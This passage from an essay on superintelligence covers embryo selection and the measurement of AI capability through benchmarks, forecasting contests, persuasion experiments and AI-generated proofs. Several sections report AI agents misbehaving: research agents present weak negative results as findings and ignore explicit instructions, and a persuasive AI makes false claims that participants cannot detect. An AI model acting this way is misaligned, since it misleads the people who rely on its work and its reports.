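Much of the dispute is about whether the technology is ready. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening, which it called "nascent and unproven". Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, says that the promises of embryo-selection companies have divided scientists. Polygenic scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry, because the original data came mostly from people of European ancestry.

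Supporters of selecting embryos for intelligence argue that parents already screen embryos for serious diseases and pay for good schools, and should be free to make this choice too. Some philosophers go further and say that parents have a duty to select the child with the best prospects. Critics point to the history of eugenics. They fear that wealthy families would buy another advantage and that society would become less accepting of people who score low on intelligence tests. Parents might also expect too much of a child they had chosen for intelligence.

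Public attitudes to embryo screening depend on what people are asked. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% of respondents approved of testing embryos for intelligence. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a newer American study in which 61% were willing to screen for non-medical traits. When participants had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

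Laws on testing and editing embryos differ between countries. American companies can sell intelligence scores for embryos, though Live Science's article argues for much stricter regulation. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for approved serious conditions. Many countries prohibit implanting an edited embryo. These rules affect when anyone might try the more powerful methods.

### Could they reach a new level?

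Choosing among five or ten embryos wouldn't produce a new kind of mind. A gain of 7 IQ points is less than half a standard deviation, and less than the average difference of 8 points between the same person's scores on two tests taken a month apart. It would make very able people more common, but almost all of them would fall within the range of intelligence found in people alive today.

Iterated selection or large-scale editing could plausibly produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive. The genetic effects would only have to keep adding up for a few standard deviations beyond today's most intelligent people, whose brains show that the human brain still works well at the edge of the current range. Such people would meet Good's standard of surpassing any man, however clever. Meeting Chalmers's standard, which is to exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds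 a mouse, would require something close to Hsu's extreme case.

It is harder to say whether they could understand ideas that we can't. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that a larger information capacity reveals patterns that a smaller one misses, an enhanced person with an exceptional working memory might grasp a theory that no ordinary physicist could learn. But the differences between very able and average people today give mixed evidence. Able people learn faster and discover more, but many others, though not everyone, can eventually learn most of what they discover.

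A change of architecture is less likely, at least from selection alone, which would combine existing variants, all from people with the same basic brain design. Evolution did produce new designs through small genetic changes, but over far longer periods and with a steady supply of new mutations. Gene editing could in principle add genes that no human has ever had, but scientists would first have to know what those genes should build. They couldn't learn this from a polygenic score, because it only ranks existing differences.

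One enhanced person would probably not outperform tens of thousands of experts, but a large population of enhanced people might. A million people as able as the best living scientists would add enormously to research, even if none of them had an idea beyond today's best minds. They would take about 25 years to grow up and train, so children conceived in 2026 would begin research careers around 2052.

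## Where do AI systems already exceed people, and how is that measured?

AI systems, unlike genetically enhanced people, are already available to test. A stopwatch is enough to show that a computer adds faster than any accountant. A machine's lead in mathematics or research is much harder to measure, because most tests rely on people to write the questions and mark the answers.

### When the questions run out

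Suppose the best student in the world gets 95 of 100 questions right on a mathematics exam. Two machines get all 100 right, so the exam doesn't show that only one of them could have answered far harder questions. Researchers call such a test saturated and usually replace it with a harder one, but somebody has to know the answers to the new questions too.

Mistakes in a test's answer key make it harder to measure the strongest performers. If 10% of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores 90%, and a weaker one who makes the same mistakes as the examiners may score higher. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics questions.

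Research papers have no answer key, so experts must judge them, and experts often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only those that are accepted. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

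Passing a test can also mean less than its designers expected. For decades, researchers tried to build a machine that could pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. They assumed that such a machine would be humanlike in other important ways. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that language models can arguably pass the test but only weakly meet those expectations. They compare this to reaching what looks like the top of a mountain and finding a higher peak behind it.

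### Opponents instead of examiners

Chess players don't need an examiner. The rules determine who won, even if nobody watching understands the moves. The Elo system turns such results into ratings. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points, $10^{-d/400}$ is one tenth, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the stronger player should collect about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 800 gives an expected score of about 0.99.

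Elo ratings can also compare players who never meet. If program A averages 0.91 points per game against program B, and B averages 0.91 against the human champion, then A is about 800 points above the champion. A direct match would measure that gap poorly, because the champion would expect only one point from 100 games, and one lucky win could double that score. By the estimates Vinding cites, a perfect chess machine would be about 718 points above the highest human rating, so the best human would expect 1.6 points from 100 games against it.

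This chain of comparisons works only if the players can be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. If A's style works well against B but badly against the champion, as rock beats scissors but loses to paper, the predicted score could be far off. Most tasks also have no rules that determine a winner. Websites that rate chatbots in this way ask visitors which of two answers they prefer, so the ratings again depend on human judgment.

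Genewein and colleagues recommend a similar method, "benchmark stitching", to put the results of many tests of different difficulty on a common scale. It treats each test rather like an opponent with its own rating. Researchers can estimate how much harder one test is than another from systems that score above 0% and below 100% on both. They can then switch to the harder test when systems approach the maximum score on the easier one, though someone still has to write the harder test.

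### Hard to solve, easy to check

Some problems are very hard to solve but easy to check. A security flaw in an operating system may go unnoticed for years, but a tester can check a claimed flaw by trying the attack on a spare computer. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user gain greater control of a computer. They also mention faster methods of multiplying grids of numbers, which mathematicians can check by working through the algebra, and new proofs, some of which software can check line by line.

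Open problems of this kind can test abilities beyond the limits of an exam, because nobody needs to know the answer in advance. They also allow a comparison with people, based on how many able people have tried them and for how long. That comparison can mislead, since some problems remain open because hardly anyone has worked on them. A fair test would fix a list of problems beforehand and report the failures and the cost as well as the successes. Even then, the results would be weak evidence of ability at tasks such as running a school, where nobody can quickly check whether a plan was good.

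### Difficulty and working time

Test-makers often rate a question's difficulty by the share of people who get it right. This stops working when nobody does, because a question slightly too hard for people gets the same rating as one far beyond them. High jumps are measured in a better way, by the height of the bar rather than the share of people who could clear it.

Researchers can rate a mental task by what it demands, such as how many items a solver must keep in mind or how many steps the reasoning takes. In multiplication, a tester can add digits until a person or AI system fails half the time, and the same scale extends above the human level. Originality and tact are harder to measure in units. A task's demands can also depend on the method used. Checking every way to place 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes would take an enormous search, but a solver who notices that there are more pigeons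 than holes can conclude immediately that at least two must share.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, mostly in programming and related work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model has a four-hour horizon if it usually completes one-hour tasks, succeeds at half of four-hour tasks, and usually fails at ten-hour tasks. These hours are how long a person takes, and the model may need only minutes.

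By this measure, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached at least 16 hours in early 2026. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If a model completes more than half of the longest tasks, its break-even point lies somewhere beyond them, and the researchers can only guess where. Adding longer tasks is labor-intensive, because timing five people on a month-long task would take about 800 hours of skilled work and yield a single data point.

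### Games, puzzles and mathematics

Board games remain the clearest case of machines surpassing people. No human can compete with the best programs at chess or Go, and giving people tools doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it.

Machines are worse at learning games that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and he started the ARC series of puzzles to measure it. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Human testers have solved all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

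The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day that September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses it to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory during the game.

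Astra reached the human standard only if its memory aids count as part of the system. People playing a short game can usually remember what they have tried without special help, so Astra's lower score, without the aids, seems the fairer measure of the model. The higher score, with the aids, is more relevant to what someone could build with it. Neither score can show that Astra is better than people at learning new games, because human testers had already solved every one.

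In mathematics, AI systems have also reached the ceiling of a test, FrontierMath Tier 4. Its problems are at the level of professional research, and a program can check the final answers. The best AI system solved about 5% of them when the tier came out in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

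The problems come from many branches of mathematics, and probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them in a reasonable time. So Astra appears to exceed the best individual at this kind of exam. But mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so the exam couldn't show that Astra exceeds mathematicians as a group.

### A prediction about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI can far outperform people only at the relatively few real-world tasks where human limits matter a great deal, as speed does in chess. In many other tasks, they expect that people already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining error is unavoidable. For example, nobody, however intelligent, has a better than 50% chance of predicting a fair coin toss.

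They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with either a person or an AI system without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

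The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
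|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI shifted opinions roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. It persuaded 48% of the people who initially opposed the proposal, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters then did slightly better, though possibly by chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

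The advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

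This looks like what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, at one task. A debater with an hour for each message might be able to write what the AI wrote, but few people would wait that long for a reply. Most of the change in opinion also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

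Participants gave up nothing by changing these opinions, so the results don't test the prediction about self-interest. The fourth experiment is a closer test. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either AI or a canvasser from a company that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of test. Discussing an older experiment in which AI tried to talk people into giving up a £20 bonus, they noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. The objection applies here too, because donating a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's interests.

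Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion therefore remains untested. A proper test would require persuading people to do something they would clearly regret, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. But the results count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI shouldn't have beaten world-class debaters by so much, even at changing opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say speed is irrelevant in most areas, but it seems to have given AI its advantage in typed conversation.

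The experiments leave out some important human comparisons. All the persuaders were strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might do better. Nobody spoke face to face. The human persuaders also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a campaign team that had its own software.

### Forecasters

Forecasting tournaments come much closer to testing the other prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a series of contests between AI forecasting bots and a team of ten "Pros", chosen for their record on the site. In spring 2026, both sides forecast the same 99 questions on subjects such as elections, the economy and technology. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.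 The bot team was made up of the ten bots with the best results on other questions.

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/p, where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 66%, and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(60/66), or about −9.5.

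The bots' average score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that they had reached −0.26. At that level, if the Pros typically gave a 50% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots gave it about 49.9%. A difference this small could easily be chance. However, four of the ten Pros still each beat every individual bot. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08.

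AI compares better with people in forecasting. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* said that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. ForecastBench is the institute's own ongoing test. An earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points. A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so a gap of 0.017 is about the difference between forecasting 70% and 73% for an event that then happens.

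There are several reasons not to read too much into these results:

- The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.
- A bot tested on past events may find pages written after them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, argues that claims of parity haven't ruled out this kind of leak or statistical noise. The Metaculus contests avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet.
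- Some systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench beat the market price they were given. About 26 would pass a standard 5% test by luck alone. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none reliably beat the price. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Copying the market may therefore explain why some bots look good, but even the best humans haven't clearly shown that they can beat the price on these questions.

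A win in the Cup is also weaker evidence than a win against the Pro team. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The article attributes the bots' strength to their research. They can do a week's research in half an hour, and one read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. An AI system's judgement may be worse than a person's, but it needs judgement less often because it can look up so much.

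The prediction about forecasting has narrowly survived so far, because AI has matched a trained team but nobody has shown that it is meaningfully better. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning would account for a tie if both sides have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. A tie would also happen if a steadily improving system were passing the human level in 2026. Later contests could distinguish the two explanations, because the bots will level off near the Pros' scores if the first is right and pull clearly ahead if the second is.

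The questions in these contests also cover only part of what forecasters do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Policymakers often care more about conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The post still rates AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, pending better measurements.

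Long-range forecasts are even harder to score. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will be halved by 2040. Nobody will know the outcome for years, and even then one result can't show whether 7% was a better estimate than 15%.

### Six days to write a paper

A research project needs many abilities at once, and some of them are hard to turn into a test question. Kirgis and colleagues examined these abilities with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out a series of actions, such as writing and running programs. They then asked the original researchers to review the papers the agents wrote. The agents couldn't copy the answers because the human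 papers weren't public.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, extra computing power for experiments, and the open web. The agents did all the engineering without human help and suggested approaches much like those in the original papers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. The original researchers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and said they would clearly reject both.

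Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They used less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They finished with hours to spare, so more speed wouldn't have helped them much.

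The study was small, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor were among the researchers, and the result suits their view of AI, although they have released the reviews so others can check them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. But Astra came out after the study, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do by the end of 2026.

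A FrontierMath problem specifies exactly what to find and has only one right answer. The agents, by contrast, had to decide which experiment would answer the question, notice when it hadn't, and start again. Genewein and colleagues call such uneven abilities "jagged", and expect the first AI system that matches a median person on most mental tasks to be far better than people at many of them.

### Half the time is not enough

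AI systems are also unevenly reliable. A person who can multiply 3-digit numbers can usually be trusted to count the pages of a report, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study broke explicit length limits. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews. Both papers had scientific faults and also failed the conference's technical requirements.

METR's headline figure can hide unreliability because it is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon, and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. The odds are even at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at eight hours and 4 to 1 at four, which is an 80% success rate. Odds of 99 to 1, a 99% success rate, require a task of just under ten minutes. Real models may not follow this rule exactly, but it shows how a system that completes two days'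 work half the time could still be unsafe to leave alone for a quarter of an hour.

How much a system's unreliability matters depends on the task. A mathematician who can check a proof by computer can let a model fail nine times and use the tenth attempt, but a company that lets a model send payments can't accept nine wrong payments to get one right. Unreliable systems can therefore exceed people at tasks where the results are easy to check long before they do so at tasks where one mistake does serious harm.

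### Which human yardsticks has AI passed?

The answer depends on whether the comparison is with individuals or with organised groups. The table gives the position at the end of 2026.

| Task | Best individuals | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Passed | Passed |
| Hard mathematics problems with known answers | Probably passed | The test can't show it |
| Persuading strangers in typed conversation | Passed for opinions and small donations | Untested |
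| Forecasting ordinary questions | Mixed: first in one contest, behind four Pros in another | Level with a team of ten |
| Open-ended AI research | Not passed in the tests so far | Not passed |

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit in the table because it has a lower standard, using games that people can solve without expert knowledge. Astra still fell well short of a perfect score with the Standard harness, even though the same model did better than almost any mathematician on FrontierMath.

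By the end of 2026, no AI system's lead over people was broad enough to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The evidence falls even further short of Genewein and colleagues' standard, which compares a system with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The largest human team in these contests had ten members and tied with the AI system.

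## Can people follow what a more capable mind produces?

People can often confirm that a machine is right without understanding why. Suppose a machine factors 8,051 into 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, but that won't help them factor 9,991. Now suppose the machine's output also includes an explanation: 8,051 is 90² − 7², and a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b). A student who understands this can notice that 9,991 is 100² − 3² and work out that it is 97 × 103.

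Under the comprehension criterion, a higher mind uses at least one idea that a lower mind can't learn. The test is whether experts who have had good teaching and made an honest effort can use the machine's idea on a new problem, or can only confirm its results. By the end of 2026, there was some evidence from both chess and mathematics.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so some of its ideas might well be unfamiliar to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

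AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for positions along the program's preferred line of play with those for a line it had rejected. They looked for weighted sums of the numbers that were higher along the preferred line, and treated each sum as a candidate concept. These concepts had no names, but the researchers could collect positions that illustrated them.

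The researchers kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters each tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

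This is the right kind of test, because the players had to apply what they had learned to new cases. But there were only four players and no control group. Each round had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain was about one extra correct answer. The researchers had also discarded every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn. Their results suggest that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but can't show whether it has others that no grandmaster could learn.

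### A proof that nobody had read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had tried for decades to find out whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

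On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that the equations can break down in this way, at least when a smoothly varying force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing would have cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

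The agents' paper is 166 pages long. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR two weeks later that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thinks it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Soon after the announcement, Gamburd wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof.

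The overall plan was much more familiar. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to make a fluid break down by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations. But the force that drove all the layers together wasn't smooth, so their work didn't meet the conditions for the prize. The agents appear to have found a way to keep it smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been following the same plan with help from several AI models. They announced proofs for related equations, including those for fluids without friction, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says rumours of a breakthrough prompted its effort. Buckmaster told NPR he believes someone had told the company about their approach, and says OpenAI offered to include him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge.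 OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs.

The dispute makes the proof harder to use as evidence about machine minds. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) asks how much of an AI system's proof was already in the hints and sketches people gave it, and in this case outsiders can't tell. The rush to publish also made the writing worse. Buckmaster says OpenAI forced him to release drafts he wasn't happy with. Yet Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his work with Alpöge to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, so a badly written paper can contain an argument an expert can follow.

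### Seventeen million lines of code

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some exceptions that mathematicians already understand.

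Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that he chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps, and he wasn't yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Reading the code at one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 12 years. One proof checker accepted it in just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

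The proof checker Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. A small core program called the kernel checks every step, so mathematicians have to trust the kernel but not the AI model that wrote the proof. But Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may not be the one people care about.

Suppose someone wants to prove the famous unproven conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If she accidentally types "every even number above 2 and below 2", Lean will accept a very short proof, because there are no such numbers. If she types "every even number from 4 to 100", Lean will accept a proof that checks 49 cases. She could also declare the conjecture an axiom and deduce it from itself, so the checkers have to look for extra axioms too. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know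 What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a safeguard against wrong statements, in which one AI model translates the code back into literal English and another compares the result with the original problem.

Checking the statement was easier for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, already defined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that on 21 November they certified "both the statement and the proof" as correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof used no extra unproven assumptions and that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks without finding an error.

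The Clay Institute has not yet awarded the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute hadn't decided how to apply rules that predate the age of AI, and that no human yet fully understood the proof.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed on 20 November that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force. This result would be stronger than OpenAI's, but the evidence for it is weaker. They released about 600,000 lines of Lean, but the proof also depends on a numerical calculation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reported later that month that the pair hadn't released this calculation and that nobody had independently checked the proof.

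Few fields outside mathematics have a proof checker like Lean. A computer can't certify that a new drug is safe by checking the reasoning of the machine that designed it. The economist Filipe Campante points out that people can test whether something works without understanding it, as they do in drug trials. But a trial can miss rare or delayed effects that someone who understood the drug might have predicted.

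### Digesting a proof

Hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told the New York Times. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin.

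Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes what that work involves. After a proof has been found and checked, someone has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then *digest* it, meaning they understand it and incorporate it into their own work. Eventually textbooks present the result in a more natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Lean makes checking much faster, but the later stages depend on people.

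*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a historical example. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. His proof was correct, but Évariste Galois soon developed a theory that explained which equations can be solved this way. The theory shows why x⁵ = 2 can be and x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can't. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper wasn't published until 1846.

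Tao warns that AI will produce proofs faster than people can digest them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers about 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) complains that the company hadn't translated all of the papers into Lean, let alone checked them all.

People have understood some of AI's discoveries very quickly, though. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. On 20 July, Alpöge announced a counterexample he had found with Claude. It sends three different points to the same place, but never does this to points very close together. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with another proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample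 to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

The counterexample is easy to check by hand, but it looks like a miracle because it works only if about 1,300 terms cancel, and they all do. A day after the announcement, Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explained most of the miracle, building on others' earlier work. Multiplying the linear expression x − 1 by the quadratic x² − 5x + 6 gives (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). But (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3) and (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2) give the same result, because any of the three factors can be the linear one, so three different inputs have the same output.

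If the result changes slightly, its roots (1, 2 and 3) also move only slightly, so we can still tell which one came from the linear factor. Inputs very close together therefore have different outputs, as long as we fix the scale of the factors and keep their roots apart. Tao then restricts the inputs so that three numbers are enough to describe each one, which produces the counterexample. He can confirm by calculation that this step works, but says he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

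There are also signs that mathematicians are digesting AI work related to the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Alpöge and a colleague published a proof, found by an unreleased version of Claude, that more than 67.25% of the zeros in question lie on Riemann's line and are "simple", meaning the function doesn't merely touch zero there. Anthropic says its mathematicians studied Claude's work to see how it related to earlier results. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof from September that more than two-thirds of the zeros have these properties, and a paper from October that raises the figure to 67.35%. AI may have helped with those papers too, so they aren't clear evidence of human understanding.

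### Why are some proofs so hard to follow?

A machine's proof might be hard to follow because it is badly written, because it is very long, or because it uses ideas that people can't grasp. Only the last reason would put the machine on a higher level by the comprehension criterion.

There is plenty of evidence of bad writing. Tao says that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and rush past the most interesting ones. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors often leave signs that they struggled with a step, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful argument, and these show readers where to slow down. If every step looks equally easy, the proof may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Alpöge has admitted that his Riemann code "is full of garbage". Gamburd argues that nothing in how companies train these systems favours readable proofs, since a proof checker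 rewards any correct proof. A machine could therefore write proofs that nobody can read even if its ideas are ordinary.

Length is also a serious obstacle. OpenAI's 166 pages became 616,000 lines of Lean, or about 3,700 lines per page. At that rate, the Riemann code would be equivalent to about 4,700 pages. This estimate is rough because the number of lines per page varies a lot and Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

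A proof can be very long and still use only ideas that people understand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations because checking them by hand would have been too tedious. Some philosophers and mathematicians questioned whether this counted as a proof, but people had devised the strategy and understood why checking those cases was enough.

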